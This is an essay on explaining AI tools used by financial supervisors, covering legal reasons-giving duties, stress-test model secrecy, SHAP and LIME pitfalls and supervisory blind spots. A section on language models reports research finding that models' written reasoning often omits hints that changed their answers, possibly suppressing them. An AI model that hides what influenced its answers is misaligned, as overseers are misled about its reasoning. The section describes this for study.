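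In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. Under the Supreme Court's 1943 judgment in *SEC v. Chenery*, a court judges a decision by the grounds on which the agency based it, so the agency's lawyers can't defend it with reasons they think of later. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority to give them when they discipline a firm. In most such cases the firm can also see the material the authority relied on and other material that might undermine the decision. If one of the authority's tools had rated the firm's conduct as harmless, the firm could probably ask to see that rating too.

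### What AI and data-protection law add

The EU AI Act's right to an explanation would normally not cover decisions based on an early-warning model for banks. The Act applies to public authorities, including EU institutions, but most of its demanding rules concern a list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing whether a person is creditworthy but not whether a bank is sound. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision. This right applies only to decisions based on a listed high-risk system, with some exceptions, and only if the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

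Some cases are borderline. A tool that helps a market regulator investigate crimes might count as law enforcement, which is on the list. Lawyers could also argue about Heimdall, the ECB's tool for vetting board candidates, because the list covers software that evaluates job applicants. But the drafters seem to have had employers in mind, and the ECB is not hiring the candidates.

Data-protection law protects only individuals, so it gives a bank no right to an explanation of its own score. Those it protects include board candidates, and directors or traders whom an authority wants to fine. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and a parallel regulation binds EU institutions such as the ECB.

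The restriction might still apply to an authority even if a human signs every decision. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted it broadly. As Górski explains, it can apply to an outside agency's credit score if the lender who receives the score "draws strongly" on it. If an authority's experts nearly always followed a tool's flags on board candidates, a rejected candidate could try to argue that the restriction applies to those flags too.

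Górski also cites the court's 2022 judgment in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about airline passenger data. The judges acknowledged that people may be unable to trace the reasons for an AI system's output, which could deprive them of the effective remedy guaranteed by Article 47 of the Charter. Opaque supervisory tools raise a similar concern. A bank's main protection, though, is still the general duty to give reasons, which is much older than AI.

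### Is a score a reason?

Whether that duty rules out an unexplained score depends on an argument with three premises:

1. A decision that forces a firm to do something needs reasons.
2. The reasons an authority gives must be the ones it actually relied on.
3. A score that nobody can explain is not a reason.

If all three are true, an authority may not rely on an unexplained score when it forces a firm to do something.

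Few people would dispute that coercive decisions need reasons. A firm that knows the reasons can point out a mistake, and supervisory staff who have to write them down may notice one themselves. But people may disagree about which decisions are coercive. A supervisor who tells a bank what she expects may change its behaviour as much as a formal order would, as the response of Brazilian banks to supervisory scrutiny suggests. Yet she may not have to give formal reasons.

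The requirement that the stated reasons be the real ones is harder to enforce. Suppose an authority raises a bank's capital requirement because of an AI score, but justifies it with a paragraph about weak governance. The bank will spend its appeal arguing about governance, and nobody will correct an error in the score. But human decisions also have causes that never appear in writing. When federal and state examiners took turns examining US banks, the federal examiners gave harsher ratings than the state examiners would have. A bank's rating therefore depended partly on whose turn it was, though presumably no examiner gave that as a reason.

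The premise about scores is the most doubtful. A patient can reasonably rely on an accurate medical test without understanding the chemistry, and one could argue that the same is true of a score from a model with a good record. In the US data discussed earlier, about 30 per cent of the banks flagged by a strict accounts-based model failed within a year, roughly a hundred times the usual rate, so a flag is surely some evidence of risk. However, that figure describes the group, and most banks in it survived. A bank may want to argue that it differs from the others, which is hard to do if it doesn't know why it was flagged. An unexplained score can therefore be a good reason to look more closely at a bank, but it is a poor reason to impose measures on it.

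If the score only decides whom to inspect, the argument is weak. An inspection takes up the bank's time, and the ECB needs a formal decision to carry one out, but that decision only has to state the inspection's subject and purpose, not why the ECB chose this bank over another. An authority could even choose some banks at random without wronging them, and what inspectors find has to hold up when checked against the bank's own records. The authority's managers most need to understand such a score, because it also directs inspectors away from other banks. A bank might still have a complaint if it were inspected every year while similar banks were never inspected, and it would need some information about the scoring to prove its case.

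If the score supports a penalty, what the authority must explain depends on how it used the score. Suppose a tool flags a series of trades, and investigators then find messages in which the traders agree to push up the closing price. The messages prove the breach, and the authority's case no longer depends on the alert. If there are no messages and the authority relies on the tool's finding that the pattern is too unusual to be innocent, the output is the evidence. To offer another explanation, the firm then needs to know which trades the tool compared and what it treated as normal. The authority must also give reasons for the size of the fine. If it let a model choose the amount and could not explain the result, it would repeat the ECB's mistake with Crédit Agricole.

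A higher capital requirement is harder to classify. The authority only has to show that the bank's risks justify more capital, not that the bank committed a breach, and it can usually point to facts such as loose lending standards. But suppose the model's output led staff to ask for an extra 2.5 per cent instead of 2. The lending standards may explain why the bank needs more capital, but not why staff chose the higher figure.

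### Justification instead of explanation

Górski's argument suggests that all this focuses too much on the model. He distinguishes between the context of discovery, which is how somebody arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the grounds that support it. A judge has to present the facts and the law, with an argument that connects them to her ruling, but nobody expects her to disclose what went on in her brain as she reached it. Górski thinks credit applicants should get this kind of justification, and that a list of a model's weights is no substitute.

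If we apply his view to supervision, an authority must be able to defend its decision independently of the model, and if it can, it doesn't have to explain the model to the bank. This would suit supervisors, because they could use a complex tool to find problems and then write their decisions in the usual way. Courts have sometimes accepted a similar arrangement. In the US case of Loomis, as Górski notes, judges tolerated a secret commercial tool for predicting reoffending because the decision had a separate rationale.

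He also compares a bank that uses an outside credit score to a judge who consults an expert. Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinions, but a judge can't justify a ruling merely by saying that an expert has decided the matter. The comparison is helpful, but it also suggests a problem for his view. The parties to a court case can usually question an expert about her methods and assumptions, and the quality of her answers affects how much weight her opinion deserves. Nobody can find out a black-box model's assumptions in this way.

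The justification may also not be independent of the AI's risk score. Staff who have seen a high score may read a bank's board minutes looking for trouble, and they can probably find some in the minutes of most banks. Evidence from outside finance suggests that officials may not look for a separate justification at all. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Górski mentions, opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families, and the authorities relied on the results without further insight into them.

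Perhaps the best test is whether the authority would have made the same decision without the score. If so, the other facts are its reasons, and the bank loses little by not knowing how the model works. Otherwise, the score was one of the reasons and needs an explanation. Officials may find it hard to answer honestly once they have seen the score, but an authority could sometimes give the file to a second team that has not seen the score and compare the two decisions.

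Azzutti and Batista want stricter rules for the tools themselves. They regard the ECB's duty to give reasons as the basis for decisions that people can understand, contest and ask a court to review. Drawing on the draft AI Act, they classify supervisors' tools by scope of application, type of data, autonomy and opacity. Tools that merely collect, organise or display data would face light requirements. Those that make recommendations using personal data, or that are somewhat opaque and autonomous, would need safeguards such as an impact assessment and a human in the loop, who must review or approve an output before it takes effect. They would ban systems that users cannot meaningfully control or understand, arguing that these turn EU banking supervision into a black box.

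What this would ban depends on what counts as understanding a tool. Nobody can fully trace how a large language model produces a sentence, so a strict reading might rule out Athena, which answers ECB inspectors' questions from a bank's documents. But an inspector can check Athena's answer against the passage it cites, and if that is enough, the ban would probably affect few of the tools the ECB has described. It would make more sense to ban certain uses than certain tools. An opaque anomaly detector does little harm to a bank's legal rights when it picks loan files for an inspector to read, but it would do a lot of harm if a fine were based directly on its output. Azzutti and Batista may agree, since scope of application is one of their four criteria.

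### Would banks game a model they could see?

Supervisors also have a practical reason to keep a model secret. Banks that know how it works may change whatever the model measures without becoming any safer. This risk has been the main objection to publishing the models that the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), uses in its stress test to project how far large banks' capital would fall in a hypothetical severe recession.

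The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes 21 component models, which together project each bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters. The models consist of formulas and coefficients based largely on historical data, and most people would not call them AI. An economist could follow them, so they were opaque mainly because the Fed did not publish them in full.

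Since 2020 the results have helped to set each bank's stress capital buffer, which it must hold on top of the minimum requirement. The calculation is:

*buffer* = *starting capital ratio* − *lowest projected ratio* + *planned dividends*

Dividends here cover four quarters and, like capital, are measured as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets. A bank that starts at 12 per cent, falls to 9.5 per cent in the test and plans dividends of 0.5 per cent gets a buffer of 3 per cent. If the Fed's models overstate the bank's credit card losses by half a percentage point of capital, the buffer is half a point too high, and the bank will struggle to prove the mistake without seeing the models.

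Until 2018 the Fed described its stress test models only broadly, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). In 2019 it agreed to publish more about certain equations and key variables, and to show how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but still held back the full models. In 2024 several business groups sued, claiming that the secrecy violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. Senior Fed officials shared some of their complaints. Volkova's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* quotes Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, on the "absence of any meaningful appeals process".

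In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the equations, variables and coefficients of its stress-test models every year, together with the reasons for its modelling choices. It would also invite comments on material changes and respond to them before making the changes. It expected this to increase confidence in the test's fairness, improve the models, help banks to plan their capital and give investors better information. Better models may be the most important benefit. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, points out that outsiders cannot verify the accuracy of confidential models, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to argue that inaccurate models could lead to a costly misallocation of banks' resources.

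The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the changes on 30 September 2026. The vote was 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Governor Michael Barr voted against, warning that the test would lose credibility and no longer effectively measure whether the largest banks had enough capital (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). In December the banking groups told the court they were dropping their lawsuit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

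Economic theory does not clearly favour either disclosure or secrecy. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) analyse a regulator that can reveal its model or keep it secret. If it reveals the model, banks game it, for example by buying assets whose risks the model understates. If it keeps the model secret, banks may avoid socially beneficial investments for fear of failing the test. The regulator can remove that fear by making the test easier, but Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure can still be better when banks have a high appetite for risk, or when a shortage of capital would not be very costly. This result comes from a theoretical model, so the Fed can't use it to estimate how much gaming to expect.

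The Fed's reforms leave banks some uncertainty. The recession scenario can still change from year to year, and banks with large trading books will now face two market shocks, of which the worse result will count. The 2025 proposal also moved the date of the balance sheets that the Fed tests from 31 December to 30 September. If draft scenarios appear in October, as they did in 2025, banks will see them only after that date. But a bank can study the published models and slowly shift towards assets that the models treat leniently. If many large banks did this, they would end up with similar risks in the areas where the test is weakest.

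It is too early to know whether this will happen. The Federal Reserve (2026) kept buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could base the new ones on models that take public comments into account. The first years of results may not settle the question, because a bank can do well in the test either by becoming safer or by learning how to pass.

Even if gaming turns out to be serious, it would justify limiting only what firms learn. Examiners and decision-makers inside the authority could still see the whole model, a court could examine it in confidence, and parliament could get figures on its errors. The authority could also tell a bank which facts raised its requirement without publishing every coefficient, although banks that compared their explanations over several years could work out much of the model.

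The danger also depends on how easily a firm can change what a tool measures. A bank can reduce its reported overdue loans by lending more carefully or by hiding them, and hiding them is risky when inspectors read the loan files. Rewording a risk report for a machine reader is much easier. Authorities therefore probably have more reason to withhold details from firms when a tool reads documents than when a model uses audited accounts.

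## What can explanation methods show, and where do they fail?

An authority can decide how much to tell a bank about its risk score only if the authority's staff know where the score came from. They can see this directly in an interpretable model, whose structure is simple enough to serve as the explanation. For example, a scorecard might add two points for fast loan growth and three for thin capital, and anybody can check the total. A model that combines hundreds of decision trees is too complex to read this way, so staff need a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards.

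An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Interpretable models provide faithful explanations automatically, but post-hoc explanations may be unfaithful, and staff can't tell whether they are by how sensible they sound.

### The case for simpler models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a decision seriously affects people, builders should use an interpretable model from the start instead of relying on post-hoc explanations of a black box. Many of these explanations are simpler models that imitate the black box. If an imitation always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box, so the imitation must sometimes be wrong. If the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, a supervisor doesn't know whether the bank she is assessing is among the other 10 per cent.

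An imitation can also match a model's results while relying on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and said the tool depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal record, which are correlated with it. An imitation of an early-warning model could similarly show a bank's region as the reason for a warning that the model had based on the bank's property loans.

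Rudin argues that complex models do not necessarily predict better than simpler ones, at least when the data are structured and the inputs meaningful. A bank's regulatory ratios fit that description well. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more from being able to read its models, because this exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

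The evidence on banks is mixed. Gaul and colleagues found that a plain logit predicted US examination ratings nearly as well as more complex methods did. Uddin (2026), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance*, compared a logit with XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, on large US banks in 2023 and early 2024. The logit had an AUC of 0.98 and XGBoost 0.99. But on a measure that depends more on how many of the flagged banks are really in distress, the logit scored 0.81 and XGBoost 0.94, a gap that would matter to an authority with few inspectors. The test had only 43 cases of distress, though, and a single bank supplied six of them because the test counted each bank once per quarter.

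In *Explainable bank failure prediction models* (2024), methods that combine many trees also beat a single decision tree. But a single tree is only one of many interpretable models, and the choice among them can matter a great deal. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several methods on seven datasets, none of them from financial supervision, using a score from 0 to 1. The logit trailed XGBoost by 0.015 to 0.616. The better of the logit and a decision tree on each dataset trailed by at most 0.19, and by less than 0.05 on five of the seven. The paper's own model, a neural network designed to be readable, came within 0.07 of XGBoost on every dataset, although researchers tend to give their own method the most care.

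*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It found no stable ranking of the methods for classification tasks, which include predicting whether a bank will fail. An authority that gets a poor result from one logit model has therefore learned that this model suits its data badly, but not that interpretability requires giving up accuracy.

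Interpretable models are most likely to lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of inputs. Generalised additive models give each input its own curve and add the curves up, so a user can inspect each curve separately. According to *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), they are often less accurate than methods like XGBoost. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) attributes the loss to data dominated by complicated interactions, and notes that additive models remain competitive on small datasets. Bank failure datasets are effectively small because few banks fail. For models of financial ratios, Rudin is probably right that interpretable models usually lose little accuracy, provided that the builders try seriously to find a good one. But dangerous combinations do exist in banking, and they also cause problems for the most popular explanation method.

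### Dividing a score among its causes

Suppose a model has two inputs. One is whether a bank has a high share of uninsured deposits, which customers may withdraw at the first sign of trouble. The other is whether the bank has large unrealised losses, meaning that bonds it still holds have fallen in value.

| Bank | Distress risk according to the model |
|---|---|
| Typical bank | 5% |
| Only uninsured deposits high | 8% |
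| Only unrealised losses high | 8% |
| Both high | 35% |

The pattern is plausible, because uninsured depositors have the most reason to run from a bank that would have to sell its bonds at a loss to repay them. A logit fitted to the first three banks, without a term for the combination, would put the fourth at only about 13 per cent.

To explain the 35 per cent, analysts often use SHAP, which attributes a prediction to the individual inputs. It is among the techniques that UK financial firms use most, according to a survey cited by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the factors are the players, and the payoff is the difference between this bank's risk and a typical bank's. The Shapley value of factor *i* is:

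φ(*i*) = Σ *w*(*S*) × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)], where *w*(*S*) = |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!

Here *S* is a set of factors other than *i*, |*S*| is the number of factors in it, and *n* is the total number of factors. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the factors in *S* have this bank's values and all others have typical ones. The sum runs over every possible *S*, including the empty set. This is equivalent to switching the factors from typical to actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the model's output when factor *i* is switched.

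With two factors there are two orders, and each gets a weight of one half. If deposits come first, they raise the risk from 5 to 8 per cent. If they come second, they raise it from 8 to 35:

φ(deposits) = ½ × (8 − 5) + ½ × (35 − 8) = 1.5 + 13.5 = 15

The calculation for unrealised losses is the same, so each factor receives 15 points. Together they add up to the full 30-point difference between the typical bank and this one, which is much of the method's appeal.

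The figure of 15 is a correct average of 3 and 27, but the model never adds or removes 15 points for anything. A supervisor who reads "uninsured deposits: +15" could easily conclude that the bank would still be at 20 per cent if it replaced those deposits with stable ones, when the model would put it at 8. She might then make the bank fix both problems, although fixing either would remove 27 of the 30 points. She might also send inspectors to every other bank with many uninsured deposits, expecting each to be 15 points riskier than normal, but the model adds only 3 points for deposits alone.

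She also can't tell from the two values that the danger lies in the combination. If the model had given 20 per cent to a bank with either factor alone, the Shapley values would still have been 15 and 15, but all her conclusions would have been correct. Some versions of the method report interactions separately. In the original example, they would give 3 points to each factor and 24 to the combination. A model that fits in a table of four rows doesn't need Shapley values, but Uddin's model has 13 inputs, and even if each could only be high or low, the table would have 8,192 rows.

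The result also depends on the baseline, which is the bank that counts as typical. Suppose the authority compares the risky bank with banks that lend to technology firms. Nearly all of these banks have many uninsured deposits. The typical one has a risk of 8 per cent and differs from the risky bank only in its unrealised losses. The explanation now attributes all 27 points of extra risk to losses and none to deposits. Both explanations are accurate, but the first shows why the bank is riskier than an ordinary bank, and the second why it is riskier than its peers. If a dashboard doesn't name the baseline, the reader has to guess which comparison it shows.

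Correlated inputs are harder to deal with. To test what happens without a factor, the method has to replace it with some other value. If it swaps in a typical value for overdue loans but leaves the bank's large provisions for those loans unchanged, the result describes a kind of bank that hardly exists. The model's training data contain few such banks, if any, so its output may be close to arbitrary. Analysts can instead fill in values that normally go together, but then a factor that the model never uses can appear important because it is correlated with one that the model does use. Neither choice is always right. Importance can also be split among near-duplicates, so that three capital ratios with 5 points each look less important than a single liquidity ratio with 10.

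### Local approximations and counterfactuals

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of a bank's data and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple model to the results, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original data. The weights in the simple model are the explanation.

Someone has to decide how much less a copy counts as it becomes less similar to the risky bank. In the invented example, if all four banks count equally, LIME gives each factor 15 points. If the typical bank counts for almost nothing, because it is least like the risky one, each factor gets nearly 27. The higher figure is a better guide to what would happen if the risky bank fixed one problem. But subtracting both factors from 35 to estimate the typical bank's risk would then give minus 19 per cent. A local approximation holds only near the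 bank it was made for, and the user usually can't see where it stops holding.

LIME explanations can also be unstable. LIME normally generates its copies at random, so two runs on the same bank may give different explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list instability among the main limits of explanation techniques, since small changes in the data can lead to drastically different explanations. A supervisor who follows a bank from quarter to quarter may see the listed reasons change while the figures barely move, and go looking for a development at the bank that never took place.

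A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the result. If the authority looks closely at every bank above 10 per cent, a counterfactual for the risky bank might be "with a low share of uninsured deposits, you would have been at 8 per cent". This avoids the main mistake people make with the Shapley values, because it shows that one repair is enough. But lower unrealised losses would have had the same effect, and a tool that shows only one counterfactual hides the alternative. When the inputs are real ratios, the developer also has to decide what counts as small. It is not obvious whether cutting uninsured deposits from 60 to 40 per cent of the total is a bigger change than cutting unrealised losses from 5 to 3 per cent of assets. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ between people, depending on circumstances that are not in the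 model.

A bank may not become any safer by following a counterfactual that changes only one input, because its actions can change other inputs too. For example, it can remove unrealised losses by selling the affected bonds, but it then realises those losses, which may reduce its reported capital.

These methods involve so many choices that they are a poor way to settle a dispute. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research that found post-hoc explanations fail in adversarial settings because they are ambiguous, can be manipulated and cannot give a single true reason. An authority and a bank's experts could both act in good faith and still pick different baselines, one that makes the bank's deposits look decisive and another that makes them look irrelevant.

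Post-hoc methods are more useful for finding faults in a model. Researchers discovered that a neural network reading X-rays was using the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment and not the patient. Rudin, a critic of post-hoc explanation, writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed this problem. If an authority's model depended heavily on the date when a bank files its returns, a rough explanation would be enough to make staff suspicious, even if it didn't show exactly how many points the date contributed.

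### What moves a model and what brings down a bank

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes the model, which may be wrong about banks. Uddin's study illustrates this. To find out which inputs mattered, he shuffled each one among the banks and measured how far the model's AUC fell. It fell by 0.309 for return on assets, a measure of profit, and by 0.252 for the share of bad loans. Shuffling any other input did not lower it. Uddin takes this as a sign that the model relies on the same factors as experienced examiners.

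However, Uddin had defined a distressed bank as one that met any of four conditions, including a return on assets below −1 per cent and a bad-loan share above 5 per cent. The model seems mostly to have learned this definition. He acknowledges the overlap but counts it as validation. The inputs also included the share of uninsured deposits and the losses on assets at market value. Neither mattered to the result, although the test period included the March 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, which had large unrealised losses on its bonds and mostly uninsured deposits. A supervisor who read the ranking as a list of what endangers banks would have overlooked both weaknesses.

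Uddin proposes a second explanation, which shows how much weight the model gives to each past quarter. It gave the riskiest bank's oldest quarter about 45 per cent more weight than the latest, and he suggests that such weights could give regulators an audit trail. But the model did slightly better when he removed the component that produces the weights, so they are weak evidence that old weaknesses matter more than recent ones. The model was also supposed to trace how trouble spreads through loans between banks, yet shuffling the links made no difference to its accuracy. Uddin deserves credit for reporting both results, because without such tests a supervisory board might have been impressed by a diagram of contagion between banks that did not explain the model's predictions.

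### When a language model explains itself

Methods such as SHAP were not designed for a language model that produces a paragraph from 300 pages of text. Staff who use such a model are more likely to rely on its citations or its written reasons.

If an inspector asks whether a bank's board has discussed interest-rate risk, a tool like the ECB's Athena might answer yes and cite the March minutes, in which the directors approved a limit. She can open the minutes and confirm this, but she can't see why the tool chose that passage. Perhaps the June minutes record a warning from the head of risk that the bank had already breached the limit. The tool's search may have missed the June passage because it was worded differently, or the language model may have received it and left it out. A log of the retrieved passages would help distinguish these cases, but it wouldn't explain the omission. An inspector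 with a correct answer and a working citation also has little reason to open the log.

Many recent language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not give a supervisor a faithful explanation of the answer. Researchers test faithfulness by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent.

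Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The share of influential hints that appeared in a model's stated reasons ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. An authority therefore can't assume that a larger model's stated reasons are more honest, and may have to repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the model.

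One of Young's hints was the user's own opinion, and on average the models mentioned it in only 53.9 per cent of the cases where it had swayed them. This should worry supervisors in particular, because an inspector who types "governance looks weak here, please assess the minutes" may get a critical assessment that gives several reasons but doesn't mention the influence of her opinion. She would then mistake her own suspicion for independent confirmation.

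It also matters which text the user sees. In a simple keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5 per cent of the models' preliminary reasoning but only about 28.6 per cent of their final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. In either case, a supervisor whose tool displays only the final answer does not see the more informative text.

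These percentages are rough. When Young classified the same cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The tests used exam questions in science and other academic subjects, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested. Nobody has shown how often a model's written reasons leave out what influenced it when it assesses a bank. But the results are enough to reject the assumption that the reasons a model writes are the ones that produced its answer.

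Checking that a model's reasoning is logical doesn't show a supervisor how the model reached its answer. According to *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), even a consistent chain of steps may be an explanation that the model composed after the fact. The paper describes a stricter test, which is to change a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Supervisors could test evidence in a similar way. If a tool's explanation for rating a chairman as dominant is that he twice cut off other directors, staff can delete those two exchanges from a copy of the minutes and run the tool again. They should repeat this several times, since a language model's answers can vary even when the input stays the same. If the rating doesn't change, the exchanges were not essential to it, although other parts of the minutes may have supported the same rating.

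Reasoning that doesn't reflect how a tool reached its output can still be useful, because a sound argument can justify a decision wherever it came from. But an inspector can't use such reasoning to work out why the tool flagged one bank and not another, or to predict what it will do with the next.

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) report in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* that some financial firms now use language models to turn SHAP values into plain prose. They warn that the result may be plausible without being faithful to the model. In the invented example, such a tool could easily turn "+15" into a sentence that is easier to read but false, such as "reducing uninsured deposits would lower the bank's risk by 15 points".

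### Should authorities give up some explainability for better performance?

*Managing explanations*, which the Financial Stability Institute published in September 2025, discusses what supervisors should require of the AI models that banks and insurers use. Most guidelines on managing model risk don't mention explainability. They do call for a firm's board to understand its models and for independent staff to check whether the models are conceptually sound, which is hard with a neural network. The guidelines apply more strictly to riskier models, so in effect they require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

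Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that authorities openly recognise a trade-off between explainability and performance. A modest version would make developers justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. A bolder version would allow some models that fall short of the explainability standard if they perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the firm would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and an automatic way to switch the model off in extreme conditions. For calculating regulatory capital, authorities could restrict such models to certain types of loan, or limit how far they may lower a bank's requirement. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that banning these models completely would stop firms from using good tools to manage their risks.

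This proposal resembles Rudin's. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. In the version that *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) attributes to her, whoever deploys the black box must prove that no such model exists. Both proposals would make developers compare their model with simpler ones, and neither would favour a black box that performs no better. The main disagreement is over how often a black box will perform better. Rudin says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed one, while Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect complex models to qualify for the exemption often enough to be worth writing rules for.

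The proposal was written for firms, and some of its reasoning does not hold when an authority applies it to its own early-warning model. A large bank can test a credit model on thousands of defaults a year. An authority that oversees 200 banks would see about three failures every five years if banks failed at the rate in the US data from 2000 to 2023. With so few cases, it could rarely establish that a complex model was unambiguously better. It could add banks that were in distress but had not failed, as Uddin did, but then the result would depend on how it defined distress.

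Explanations are also worth more to a supervisor than to a lender that processes thousands of similar loans, because she often has to combine the score with facts that are not in the data. Rudin makes this point about judges. COMPAS doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, so a judge has to add that herself, and many judges may not know it. A supervisor may have learned that a bank's owner has promised new capital. If the model uses the bank's share price, which rose on rumours of the promise, part of the good news is already in the score, and she will count it twice unless she knows what the model used. A more accurate score could therefore lead to a worse assessment. (Whether staff actually use explanations well is a different matter.)

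There is also no independent body to grant a supervisory authority the exemption. A supervisor with no stake in a bank's opaque model can refuse to allow it, but an authority that wants to use such a model would be judging its own request, even though others would bear most of the harm from its mistakes. Better average accuracy also doesn't give a bank the reasons it is entitled to.

For tools that choose loan files, the trade-off makes much more sense. Staff learn whether each alert was justified when they open the file, so an authority could soon find out whether an opaque detector picks more bad loans than a simple rule. If it also opened a random sample of files the tool hadn't flagged, it could estimate how many bad loans each method misses.

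An authority usually has no interpretable model to compare with a language model. A scorecard cannot process board minutes, so the alternatives are a keyword search or a member of staff with enough time to read them. The relevant test is whether people find more of what matters in a set of documents with the tool than without it, and an explanation of the model's inner workings would not show this.

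## How can an AI tool create blind spots in supervision?

Supervisors usually want an explanation when a tool flags a bank, but they have less reason to ask why a bank got a low risk score. Explanation methods therefore do little to reveal the banks that a tool wrongly passes. Every tool misses some banks, but a blind spot is worse than an occasional miss because the missed cases have something in common, and the authority can go on missing them for years without knowing it.

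AI tools can create blind spots in five ways: staff may train a model on past kinds of trouble; they may update it only with what they find at the banks they inspect; markets may change after the training; several teams or authorities may rely on the same tool; and firms may start to write their reports to suit the software that reads them. The best evidence comes from US tax audits, followed by research on how listed companies word their filings. Neither is about financial supervision, and most of the other support is theory and arithmetic.

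### Training on past kinds of trouble

An early-warning model gives a ratio a large weight only if that ratio helped to tell troubled banks from sound ones in the past. Suppose interest rates were falling in that period and most of the troubled banks had made bad property loans. Falling rates raise the price of existing bonds, so banks with many long-term government bonds did well. A model fitted to these data may treat such bonds as a sign of strength and give a low risk score to a bank that stands to lose a great deal when rates rise.

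More data help only if they include the new kind of trouble, and by the time enough banks have failed from it to supply those data, much of the damage is done. But Correia and colleagues found that US bank failures as far back as 1863 could be predicted from simple public accounts, so most trouble probably shows up in familiar ratios. The blind spot would mainly cover banks with unfamiliar weaknesses, and the early stages before those weaknesses appear in the accounts.

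Tools that don't learn from past failures can have a similar problem. An anomaly detector picks out banks that differ from the rest, so if most banks take up the same risky product in the same year, none of them stands out. If inspectors copy their questions for the ECB's Athena tool from earlier inspections, the answers may all miss a new problem described in a bank's documents.

### Inspecting only the banks a tool flags

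Suppose an authority oversees 1,000 banks, of which 20 are in trouble. Its tool catches 80 per cent of the troubled banks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

| | In trouble | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The authority can carry out 65 inspections and uses them all on flagged banks. Inspectors find 16 troubled banks and make them recognise their losses. Nobody reads the loan files at the other four troubled banks, so their accounts continue to look better than they should. Some of these four may recover, but the authority will probably learn about the others only when they are close to failure, perhaps years later.

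When staff review the tool at the end of the year, they know of 16 troubled banks, and the tool flagged every one, so its catch rate appears to be 100 per cent when it is actually 80. Its false alarms are much easier to see, because 49 inspections found nothing seriously wrong. Managers may well respond by raising the threshold for a flag, which would avoid some wasted inspections but also let more troubled banks through.

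Staff then retrain the model and must decide how to treat the 935 banks they didn't inspect. If they record them all as sound, the data will label four troubled banks as healthy, and the new model will learn to rate similar banks as safe. If they leave the 935 out, the model will learn nothing from those four. It will also be trained only on the 65 inspected banks, which are unrepresentative because a quarter of them are in trouble, compared with 2 per cent of all banks.

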